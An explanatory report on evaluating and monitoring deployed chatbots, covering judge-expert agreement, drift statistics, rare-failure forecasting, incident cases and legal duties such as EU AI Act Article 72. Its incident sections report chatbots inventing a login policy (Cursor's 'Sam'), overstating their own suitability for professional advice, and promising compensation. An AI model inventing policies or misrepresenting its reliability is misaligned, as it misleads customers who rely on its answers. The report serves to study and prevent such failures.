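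The example also shows that matching averages are weak evidence that a judge agrees with an expert. Both report 90% accuracy, yet the judge missed six of the ten bad answers and rejected six good ones. A deployer should look at these two errors separately, because rejecting a good answer wastes a reviewer's time, while passing a bad one may cost a parent the childcare money.

A single kappa for the whole test set can also hide weak spots. In the German statutory cases, the automated judge agreed with a legal expert much more closely on outcomes than on citations. A deployer could trust it to grade outcomes and have a lawyer check the citations.

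Automated judges can make mistakes unrelated to the rule. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025), a developer's account of testing another chatbot, reports that an automated scoring tool often marked good answers as wrong, apparently because they differed in length from the reference answer. Experts can test for this by giving the judge a short and a long version of the same correct answer. They also need to recalculate kappa when the provider replaces the judge's model, since the old value applies only to the previous model.

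### Where expert review falls short

Experts disagree, sometimes about what counts as an error. Neidle called the chatbot's answers misleading, the department called them appropriate, and Bearing & Course Advisory objected to the missing income limit whether or not the childcare conclusion was right. HealthBench found that its model judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, which reflects well on the judge but also means the physicians often differed. A deployer can have two experts grade the same answers and calculate kappa for their agreement before comparing a model judge with either expert. If kappa is only 0.5, the criteria probably need rewriting.

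Expert review takes a lot of time. The 1,084 pairs that GDS scored correspond to about 4.5% of the questions in the web pilot. Scoring them at five minutes each would take one person 90 hours. Covering all 23,838 questions would take almost 2,000 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and the chatbot might have changed several times by the end.

An expert in one field can miss a problem in another. The Department for Business and Trade corrected Google's figures with the current fee for registering a company, but the question was about setting up a charity, which doesn't have to be a company. A charity lawyer would first have asked what legal form the charity would take. GOV.UK Chat covers topics from visas to pensions, so no single reviewer can judge all its answers. Questions that span two fields, such as how a benefit affects someone's immigration status, need a reviewer from each.

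Reviewers also get tired. After two hundred correct answers in a row, even a careful lawyer may start to skim, which makes a missing exception easy to overlook. Deployers can measure this by slipping some answers with known errors into each session and comparing how many the reviewer catches early and late in it.

A confident answer can change the expert's own judgement, which is perhaps the most serious problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group classified about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from about 80% to 20%. Checking a tax answer is different from reading X-rays because the reviewer can look up the statute, but a reviewer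 who starts from a fluent answer may still not look for what it leaves out.

In GDS's 2023 pilot, some members of the public underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Specialists may be more sceptical, but it is still safer to have them write down the deciding conditions before they see the chatbot's answer, as in the approval step for new test questions. A tax lawyer who has already noted "£100,000, adjusted net income, each parent" will notice at once if the answer omits the limit.

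## Monitoring a system in use

Once the public starts using a system, the deployer no longer controls the questions, and experts will see only a small share of the answers. The deployer has to choose which answers to check, and must also look for other signs that something has gone wrong.

### Testing whether the questions have changed

Automatic drift detection compares recent questions with those from a reference period, ideally one in which expert reviews went well. Suppose the housing advice service has sorted 1,000 questions from the spring by topic and now does the same with 500 from October.

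| Topic | Spring | October | Spring share (p) | October share (q) | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 300 | 140 | 30% | 28% | 0.0014 |
| Repairs | 250 | 115 | 25% | 23% | 0.0017 |
| Deposits | 200 | 90 | 20% | 18% | 0.0021 |
| Eviction | 100 | 85 | 10% | 17% | 0.0371 |
| Other | 150 | 70 | 15% | 14% | 0.0007 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 100% | 100% | 0.0430 |

The last column shows the Population Stability Index (PSI), which Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, describes as the dominant tool in industry:

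PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p/q),

summed over the topics. A topic whose share stays the same adds nothing, and any rise or fall adds a positive amount. Here eviction accounts for 86% of the total.

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change and one of 0.25 or more calls for action, so October's 0.0430 would pass as normal. Ba objects that these limits have no statistical basis, because the size of a chance difference depends on the number of questions and topics. The proper test multiplies the PSI by nm/(n + m), where n and m are the numbers of questions in the two periods, which gives 333.3 × 0.0430 = 14.3. If the mix of questions hadn't changed, the result for five topics would exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time and 13.3 only 1% of the time, based on the chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of topics). The rise in eviction questions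 is therefore probably real.

With small samples, the rule of thumb errs in the other direction. If the service compared 50 questions from each period, a PSI of up to 0.38 could be due to chance. With 50,000 from each period, any PSI above 0.0004 would be statistically significant, even if the change were trivial. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every drift test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

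The index also fails when a topic is missing from one period, because the formula then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. This happens when people start asking about a new housing subsidy, for example. For such cases, Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each period with the average of the two. Running many tests at once also makes false alarms more likely. A service that tracks 21 independent features, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 66% chance of at least one false alarm each time it runs the tests, so it needs a stricter limit for each feature.

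Privacy rules may forbid a deployer's staff to read users' questions. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft handles this in an office assistant with hundreds of millions of users. Software, including a language model, labels each session on 21 features, such as the user's intent, the tone and the expected length of the output, and only the labels leave the protected system. Microsoft then compares them with the labels of its test questions to check that the tests still resemble what people ask. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means the test questions come no closer than a random reshuffling would. Artificial test questions generated from the labels scored about 0.9. But a test set could match real use in tone, length and intent and still contain no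 question about an amended rule, unless one of the labels records which rule a question depends on.

### What no test on questions can detect

If tenants ask the same mix of questions in January as in December, a drift test that uses only the questions gives the same result whether or not the Bundestag amended the Civil Code in between. Such an amendment changes which answers are correct, P(y|x), but not the mix of questions, P(x). *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) calls this kind of drift impossible to detect without correct answers to compare against.

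Monitoring the model's answers doesn't help either, because an unchanged model keeps giving the same answers to the same questions, with the same confidence, after those answers stop being correct.

Solozobov demonstrated this with records of 1.37 million loans and four monitors that covered a credit-scoring model's inputs, scores and confidence. The monitors reacted when he altered the borrowers' data. When he altered only the outcomes the model was supposed to predict, none of them reacted in any period, because none of them uses the outcomes.

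A new rule often prompts new questions. Tenants who have read about the amendment may ask whether an email is now enough, and a drift test could detect the increase in such questions. But the tenants most at risk are those who haven't heard of the change, and they word their questions as before.

The deployer needs either labels, which are correct answers from someone who knows the current rule, or notice that the rule has changed. Lenders have to wait for labels, because it can take one to three years to learn whether a borrower repays. Changes in law are easier to track because the state publishes each amendment, usually before it applies, so the deployer knows when to start checking the affected answers. An organisation also knows when it changes its own rules, such as a returns policy, but the person who changes them has to tell the person who runs the chatbot.

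Tracking the error rate in reviewed answers can reveal a changed rule, but the rate alone doesn't identify the cause. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) shows that error-based detectors also raise the alarm when only the mix of questions has changed, as when a wave of terminations brings in more of the hardship questions that a model already handled badly. Comparing error rates within each topic helps distinguish a changed rule from a changed mix. If the model gets eviction questions wrong as often as before but receives more of them, the mix is the likely cause.

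### How an average hides a failure

Suppose 2% of all questions depend on an amended rule. The error rate on these rises from 5% to 80% and stays at 5% on the rest. The overall rate becomes

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 80% = 6.5%.

An expert who checks 200 random answers can expect to find about 13 errors instead of 10, because only about four of the questions depend on the amended rule. Even if the true error rate were still 5%, about one such sample in five would contain 13 or more errors, so the result would give nobody a reason to investigate.

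The failure becomes obvious if the deployer separately evaluates questions that depend on the amended rule. Among 60 such questions, the expected number of errors rises from 3 to 48. Checking them takes five hours, at five minutes per answer. A random sample of all questions would need about 1,400 answers, or almost 120 hours of work, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in the overall error rate from 5% to 6.5% (with a 5% risk of a false alarm).

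Such questions make up 2% of the total, so the log must hold about 3,000 questions to include 60 of them. The deployer can pick out those for which the system retrieved section 574b, but this leaves out any for which it failed to retrieve the section, and these are especially likely to have wrong answers. Searching the log for words such as "object" and "notice" would find some of them. A small service may have to wait months for 60 real questions and can use the experts' test questions in the meantime.

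Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, also warn that in hospitals a good average can hide a decline for one group of patients. They propose separate statistical tests for whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount, followed by a search for the patients affected. They limit their argument to models that predict things such as a diagnosis or a risk, and leave out language models. According to a review they cite, only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

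### When reviewers find no errors

An expert may check many answers and find nothing wrong. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent, randomly chosen answers contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if n answers contain no failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 60 correct answers, the rate could still be as high as 5%. Excluding a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 answers, or 250 hours at five minutes each.

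Oda observed no errors in 40 runs of a new drift detector and reports an upper bound of about 9% on the error rate. The rule of three (3/n) gives 7.5%. Oda probably used a two-sided interval, which makes the bound about 3.7/n.

The rule of three assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If a model judge catches only four in ten bad answers, as in the invented comparison with an expert, it would have to check 7,500 answers without finding a failure to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A low bound on the overall failure rate also doesn't apply to each type of question. Only about 60 of 3,000 random answers would depend on the amended rule, so even if all 3,000 were correct, the failure rate on that rule could be as high as 5%. If the experts checked those 60 before the amendment took effect, they would have to check a new set.

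### Forecasting rare failures

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly by researchers at Anthropic, estimates the risk of failures that have not yet appeared in testing. The researchers measure how likely each test question is to cause the failure, for example by asking it many times. This gives more information than checking a single answer, because a question that nearly always gets an acceptable answer may still cause the failure in 1% of attempts.

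They then look at how this probability grows among the worst questions. Q(n) is the failure probability that only one question in n reaches or exceeds. In their data, −ln Q(n) shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold, a pattern they fit to the ten worst questions in the test. For example, if the worst 1% of test questions have a failure probability of at least 1%, and the worst 0.1% have one of at least 5%, then −ln Q falls from 4.61 to 3.00, a factor of 0.65. Applying the same factor again gives 1.95 for the worst question in 10,000 and 1.27 for the worst in 100,000, which are failure probabilities of about 14% and 28%.

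Tests of the method used Claude models from 2024 and failures such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. When 900 questions were used to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

The method assumes that questions asked after deployment come from the same distribution as the test questions, so the forecast can be wrong if the inputs shift. Jones and colleagues tested it only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, and ten questions are a small sample for an estimate.

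Advice on rules is also hard to grade. In one experiment, researchers generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions and had a program search them for a keyword. No keyword separates right from wrong answers about childcare support. A model judge could grade them, but the judge in the invented comparison wrongly rejected 7% of good answers. If only 1% of answers were wrong, most of the answers it rejected would be good.

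The method can also miss failures caused by superseded rules. If one question in 10,000 depends on an obscure amendment, a test of 1,000 questions will probably include none of these. The model may get every one of them wrong, and the failure probabilities of the other questions would not reveal it. The method is better suited to failures that occur by chance, such as an occasional invented deadline.

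### Signals from users, staff and other models

Some warnings take little effort to collect because they arise in normal use. Users may press a thumbs-down button or write that an answer is wrong. A correction such as "this changed in January" can reveal a superseded rule if someone reads it and checks the source, though the user may be the one with the outdated page. Levit and colleagues had ratings for 5,300 sessions in which Microsoft's assistant created a document, of which 70.5% were positive. Someone who asked for a presentation can see whether the slides are any good, but most people who ask about a rule do so because they don't know it, so a tenant who reads a clear explanation of a lapsed rule has no reason to complain.

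Ratings also come from an unrepresentative group. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, quote an expert who expects people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. A change in the share of negative ratings on one topic is therefore more useful than the share itself.

The deployer can also count, by topic, how often the system declines to answer or hands a question to a person. If it suddenly declines half of all questions about deposits, the search index may have lost a page. A sudden drop in hand-overs can be just as worrying, because the model may have started giving unsupported answers. Neither figure is likely to change when a rule lapses and the old page stays in the index, because the system still finds an answer there, with nothing to show that it is out of date.

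Hand-over protects the person asking and also provides labels with little extra work, because the employee's correct answer can be compared with the one the model would have given. These labels are a biased sample, since the model hands over questions that are difficult for it but keeps those it answers confidently and wrongly. The deployer can correct for this by also sending staff a small random sample of questions, and when a rule changes, it can send them every question on that rule until the system passes its tests. For a service with 3,000 questions a month, a rule that affects 2% of them would mean 60 extra hand-overs, about three per working day.

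Disagreement between models is another possible warning sign. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a monitor based on it. The researchers tested the monitor on images and healthcare data, but not on language models, and found it somewhat erratic from run to run. A deployer could ask two models the same question and have an expert review the cases where they differ. This would reveal the change to section 574b if only one model had learned the amended version, but not if both had learned mainly from the same two decades of web pages, because they would then agree on the old rule. Comparing a model's answer from stored knowledge with its answer from the retrieved text may work better, because a difference could mean that the rule has changed since training, though it could also mean that the search found the wrong page.

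### When the provider replaces the model

In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou found substantial differences in accuracy and style between versions of ChatGPT, as *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) recounts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised how the study measured these differences. Its test of whether models could recognise prime numbers contained only primes. The older GPT-4 nearly always answered that a number was prime and the newer one nearly always that it wasn't, so a change in the model's usual answer looked like a sharp drop in ability. Any test set whose questions all have the same answer has this flaw.

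*RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when a system should answer a question and when it should pass it on, recommends running a fixed set of questions through the old and new versions and calculating the share of questions whose type of outcome changes. The housing service, for example, could do this with 500 questions.

| | New model answers | New model declines | New model hands over | Total |
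|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model answered | 418 | 8 | 14 | 440 |
| Old model declined | 12 | 17 | 1 | 30 |
| Old model handed over | 20 | 1 | 9 | 30 |
| Total | 450 | 26 | 24 | 500 |

The new model answers 90% of the questions and the old one answered 88%, but the outcome changed for 56 questions, or 11.2%. An expert should begin with the 20 that the old model handed over to a person and the new one answers, because the service may have had good reason to have a person handle them. Some of the 56 changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which the service can estimate by running the old model twice.

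The outcome stayed the same for the 418 questions that both models answered, but their answers may differ, so *RADE* also checks whether the answers are correct. It recommends adding new questions as well, since the fixed set may no longer resemble what people ask. If the provider offers both versions for a time, the deployer should run all these tests before switching. Running a few questions every day would help catch an unannounced replacement.

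### How often to check

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers to find out how organisations monitor AI systems after release and what stops them from doing it well. Its report (Rao and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) sorts the material into six categories of monitoring: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure runs reliably, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with rules, and what large-scale effects it has.

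Domain drift belongs mainly in the first category, which the report calls functionality. In this category, the report lists a lack of tools for comparing models and a lack of agreed baselines for measuring decline. It also lists three obstacles: missing reference answers, the effort of tracking performance over long periods, and the difficulty of detecting drift. Reference answers are often late, expensive or unavailable, and without them an evaluator may have no reliable way to tell whether a model's answer is correct.

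NIST's report offers little on drift beyond questions from the workshops, such as how to tell when a model has become stale. The only paper it cites on the subject, by Dolin and colleagues, excludes generative AI, which is the report's main focus. The report therefore has no evidence on how well drift detection works for language models. It describes the field as of June 2025, when its literature search ended.

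The report leaves open how often a system should be monitored. Workshop participants asked whether reviews should follow a calendar, respond to events, or both. For rules, a deployer can at least estimate how many wrong answers a delay will cause. If 60 questions a month depend on an amended rule and the system gets 80% of them wrong, it gives 48 wrong answers a month. An unnoticed change will have happened, on average, halfway between two reviews, so the system would give about 72 wrong answers before the next review if reviews are every three months, and about 24 if they are monthly. The deployer can test the system for an announced amendment before the new rule applies, so regular reviews are for catching changes that nobody reported.

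### Five years of IRS chats

The tax collection branch of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) introduced an automated chatbot in December 2021, alongside a live chat with employees that had begun as a pilot in 2017. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, found that the IRS had no performance measures for either chat service and had not assessed whether they were accurate or effective. The IRS had nevertheless expanded the programme and made the live chat permanent.

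After an automated session, the chatbot asked users two questions about whether the information had been helpful. It then thanked them and told them that the IRS was collecting their feedback to improve the service. When the auditors asked for the results, officials said they neither collected nor reviewed the responses. The live chat had not offered a survey since September 2022.

The IRS kept statistics on its live chats, but they were unreliable. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allowed three. Records for 2023 and 2024 list 54% of 635,684 live chats as unresolved, which includes people who left before reaching an employee. The total number of chats is too high because staff entered several outcomes for some of them. When employees told someone to phone instead, they had no way to record why, so the IRS could not learn from these referrals which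 questions its chat service failed to resolve.

The chatbot gave preprogrammed answers on set topics, which users reached through menus or by typing keywords, and IRS officials confirmed that it used no generative AI. Because it was not a language model, the audit provides no evidence about how accurate language models are or how their accuracy changes over time. The audit concerns how the IRS managed the chatbot, and the IRS could have left a language model unmeasured in the same way.

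The auditors found many of the faults by trying the chatbot themselves. It failed to recognise or respond sufficiently to 44 of the 53 keywords they typed in, and in some cases it displayed computer code. They also followed 206 paths through the menus and found 29 with responses that needed improvement, such as broken links. The IRS says it has since corrected the links and the insufficient keyword responses and has asked its supplier to add keyword search to the Spanish version. TIGTA lists the recommendation as open.

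## What happened when gaps went unnoticed, and who must keep checking

New York City's chatbot for business owners stayed online for 22 months after journalists first reported its errors. The city launched it in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its digital services, and promised trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service. In March 2024, The Markup (2024), an outlet that investigates technology, and the local newsroom THE CITY reported that the chatbot was telling businesses they could do things that city law forbids.

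### New York's old minimum wage

The clearest outdated answer was about the minimum wage. The city's rate rose from $15 to $16 an hour at the start of 2024, but Allen (2024), in *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*, found that the chatbot still gave the old figure on 4 April. By then, an employer who relied on it would have underpaid each full-time worker by about $540. The magazine Entrepreneur got the same answer and also asked about a card surcharge rule that had taken effect in February. The table compares four of the published answers with the law.

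| Question | Chatbot's answer | Correct answer | Rule in force since | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the minimum wage? | $15 | $16 | Start of 2024 | Superseded rule |
| Must a shop display the total price including the card surcharge? | No | Yes | February 2024 | Superseded rule |
| May a shop refuse cash? | Yes | No | November 2020 | Unclear |
| May an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No | Before the launch | Probably not an outdated rule |

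The wage rule changed while the chatbot was in use, so $15 would have been right at launch. The model may have taken the old figure from its stored knowledge or from a city page that nobody had updated, and each needs a different fix. The law on cash was almost three years old when the chatbot launched. Many American cities have no such law, so the model may have learned the usual rule and missed the local exception, or it may have learned from text about New York that predates the law. In its answer on tips, the model may have confused similar rules, since employers can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage. These explanations are inferences from the dates and the wording, because neither Microsoft nor City Hall told Allen what caused the errors.

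City officials had publicly praised the chatbot that same month. At a panel in March, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer had led to a lawsuit, and said "That can't happen to government". The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) quotes him from a recording. After the investigation appeared, Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online, and the city added a warning not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. The chatbot told a reporter who asked that it was suitable for professional business advice.

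The city later improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would answer. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of the new mayor's transition team had seen the reporting and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money. In January 2026 Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, and by 4 February the city had taken it down.

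One test question, asked again on 1 January 2024, would have revealed the wage error. To find the cash error, someone who knows the city's consumer law would have had to list the points on which New York differs from most other places and write a question for each.

### Air Canada's refund

The dispute that Kim mentioned began on 11 November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduction within days and did not get it. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the case in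 *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024).

The customer found the error, and it took him about three months to get Air Canada to acknowledge it. In February 2023, after he sent a screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

Nobody has shown that a language model generated the Air Canada chatbot's answer. The airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, when many customer-service chatbots gave answers that employees had written in advance. An employee may have written this one from an earlier policy or misread the current one, or a language model may have generated it. Later accounts often treat the answer as a language model's invention, which the decision does not support. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*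 (2026), for instance, calls the refund policy fabricated.

Whatever the cause, a reviewer could have found the contradiction in a minute by clicking on the link in the chatbot's own reply.

### Cursor's login policy

In April 2025, Anysphere's programming tool Cursor began logging some users out when they switched between machines. Those who wrote to customer support got a reply from "Sam" saying that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that Sam was an AI system and that the policy did not exist.

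The model invented this policy rather than repeating an old rule, since customers had always been free to use Cursor on several machines. Anysphere had just changed how Cursor handled login sessions, and the logouts appear to have come from a timing fault on slow connections, according to a report in The Register reprinted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. Users therefore started asking about a problem that was probably new to the support system, which is a small case of input shift. Anysphere hasn't published what documents the system had in its input, so any explanation of why it made up a policy is a guess.

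Customers noticed quickly because they could compare experiences on Reddit and Hacker News. According to CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, the company issued its correction three hours after the Reddit discussion began. By then, some customers were already announcing that they would cancel. The company refunded the developer who raised the issue and began labelling AI replies in its support emails.

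A simple check before sending would have stopped the reply. Each time the model cites a policy, a program can look for it in the company's current list and hold the email for an employee if it isn't there. The sudden run of questions about logouts would also have warned anyone who was counting questions by topic.

### Why known cases give no failure rate

These errors became public because someone was able to see them. Moffatt asked for money and didn't get it, Cursor's customers talked to each other, and journalists in New York tested answers against the law. GOV.UK Chat's errors at launch came out when a tax specialist asked it questions.

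Other errors go unreported because the people affected don't notice them. If Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Moffatt that the airline offered no bereavement fares, he would probably have paid full price and never complained. The tenant who believes that an emailed objection is invalid and moves out would probably not complain either. Public cases therefore probably underrepresent false denials of something a person was entitled to, relative to false promises that a company later refuses to honour.

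The number of complaints depends on two unknowns:

reports = answers × error rate × chance that someone notices and reports the error.

Ten error reports from 100,000 answers could mean an error rate of 0.1% if people report one error in ten, or 10% if they report one in a thousand. Collections such as the AI Incident Database, which lists the Cursor case as Incident 1039, can show how systems fail, but a deployer has to have experts check a random sample of answers to find out how often a system fails.

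The cases are also weak evidence of which kind of failure is most common, because a made-up policy is easier to spot than a lapsed one. Nobody can find a source for a made-up policy, while an old minimum wage still appears on many web pages.

### Who answers for a wrong answer

Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation. Under Canadian law, he had to show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it told him something untrue or misleading, that it was careless in doing so, that he reasonably relied on what it told him, and that he lost money as a result.

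Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He said that a chatbot is part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on the site. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but Rivers answered that it had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

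He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The decision contains two addition errors of C$10 each, both in the airline's favour, so by its own figures the damages should have been C$670.88.) A sum this small gives a large company little financial reason to pay for expert review, though the publicity may give it a reason.

The ruling also has limited reach. The American Bar Association's Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, who practise in South Africa, add in *AI chatbots and corporate liability* that it does not bind courts there. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never submitted them, so the tribunal did not decide whether such terms could have protected the airline. The tribunal applied a standard of reasonable care, so a company that had regularly tested its chatbot against its own policies would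 have a defence that Air Canada, as far as the decision shows, did not offer.

Two rulings from 2026 point in different directions. In May, the Munich Regional Court held Google directly liable for AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, after they wrongly linked two publishing companies to scams (LG München I, 2026). The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google could not use the legal protection that search engines and hosting services have for other people's content. According to PPC Land, which covers online marketing, the court reasoned that the summaries had their own wording, that they contained claims found in no source, and that the victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. The court also rejected Google's argument that users should check the results themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI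 Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) points out that this was an interim injunction, and Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) in June that it intended to appeal. The injunction protects the people a false statement is about. It forbids Google to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, but it doesn't establish that a reader who misses a deadline because of an outdated summary could claim compensation.

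One user in China sought compensation for a chatbot's error. According to the news site Sixth Tone, a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university in June 2025, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he showed it evidence, it promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed his claim in January 2026. The court reasoned that an AI system is not a legal person, so its promise did not bind the developer. The law firm Gowling WLG describes the standard as fault-based, so a wrong answer alone does not make the developer liable.

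The tribunal in Canada and the court in Hangzhou both declined to treat a chatbot as a person, but the customer won in Canada and lost in Hangzhou, probably because the chatbots served different purposes. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to explain its own fares, and only Air Canada could say what those fares were. Liang's chatbot was answering a general question about somebody else's university, and he already knew the answer was false when it made the promise. If this reading is right, deployers run a greater risk when their chatbots explain their own rules, and they are also best placed to check those answers.

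Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a commentary on legal risk, argues that besides correcting an error, an organisation may have to investigate it, find out whether other users got the same answer, and repair the harm, depending on the circumstances. Air Canada said that it would update its chatbot. The decision mentions no search for other passengers who had received the same advice.

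### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

Courts deal with errors after they harm someone. Article 72 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to look for errors while the systems are in use, a duty known as post-market monitoring.

The provider must write a monitoring plan, then collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use. The data can come from deployers or other sources. The provider uses it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's lifecycle. A system that keeps applying a superseded rule could therefore fail to comply with the Act even if nobody has changed the system since its release.

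Deployers have a smaller role. Article 26 requires them to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, report problems to the provider and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights, so a refused refund would not qualify.

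Whether a chatbot is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess whether someone qualifies for essential benefits, and those that rate people's creditworthiness. A chatbot that only explains the rules for a benefit is generally not on the list. If a benefits office used a general-purpose chatbot to assess applications, the chatbot would be high-risk, and Article 25 could make the office its provider, with all of a provider's duties.

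If the MyCity, Air Canada and Cursor chatbots had operated in the EU, Article 72 would probably not have covered them, since they gave people information and made no decisions. "Sam" would have raised a different problem under Article 50, which requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. The companies that train general-purpose models have separate duties on documentation and, for the most capable models, on large-scale risks. None of these duties requires them to keep a model up to date with German tenancy law.

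The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses on the Act's list and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that this law had entered into force.

### Change control plans for medical software

In the United States, a manufacturer that wants to significantly change an authorised medical device normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first. This discourages manufacturers from retraining a model whose accuracy has slipped. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA can approve future changes in advance, together with the original device.

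The agency's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled software divides such a plan into a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For an invented program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, the planned modification might be retraining on images from new cameras. The protocol might require the program to find at least 90% of the diseased eyes in 2,000 new images graded by eye specialists, and to perform no worse than before on older cameras. The assessment would cover what could go wrong, such as more missed cases among patients with cataracts. If the retrained version finds 92% and passes the other tests, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again, but the plan doesn't cover releasing a version that finds only 88%.

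The plans are voluntary and cover only changes that the manufacturer foresaw. Suppose a medical society lowers the threshold at which patients should see a specialist. The photographs look the same as before, but the correct advice for some of them has changed, which is concept drift. A plan that covers only new cameras would not allow the manufacturer to change the threshold. Having a plan also doesn't guarantee that anyone notices the new guideline, although the FDA's guidance recommends including ways to monitor the device after an update.

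General chatbots mostly fall outside this system. The FDA regulates software that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. ChatGPT is therefore not normally a medical device when it answers a question about blood sugar, but a product built on the same model and sold to diagnose diabetes could be one. US law also exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, as long as the doctors can review the basis for its recommendations themselves.

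### Do such duties catch drift?

Supporters of these duties can point to the US tax authority, which ran its chatbot for years without measuring its accuracy, and to a review cited by Dolin and colleagues, which found monitoring plans for few AI healthcare tools. A legal duty makes someone responsible for monitoring and gives them a reason to pay for it. It also means that records exist when someone discovers an error. A deployer that finds a wrong income limit can search six months of logs for everyone who received it, and a regulator can ask whether the deployer did so.

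A company can formally comply with Article 72 and still miss domain drift. The article requires monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and its risks, but doesn't specify which measurements to take. A provider could plan to report average accuracy each quarter and test users' questions for drift, yet both measures could miss a superseded rule. An inspector would struggle to fault such a plan, because NIST's 2026 report on monitoring found no agreed baselines for measuring decline. The Act originally required the European Commission to issue a binding template for these plans, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing it with guidance. This would spare companies from filling in fields that don't suit their product, but also give them more room to choose measurements that look good.

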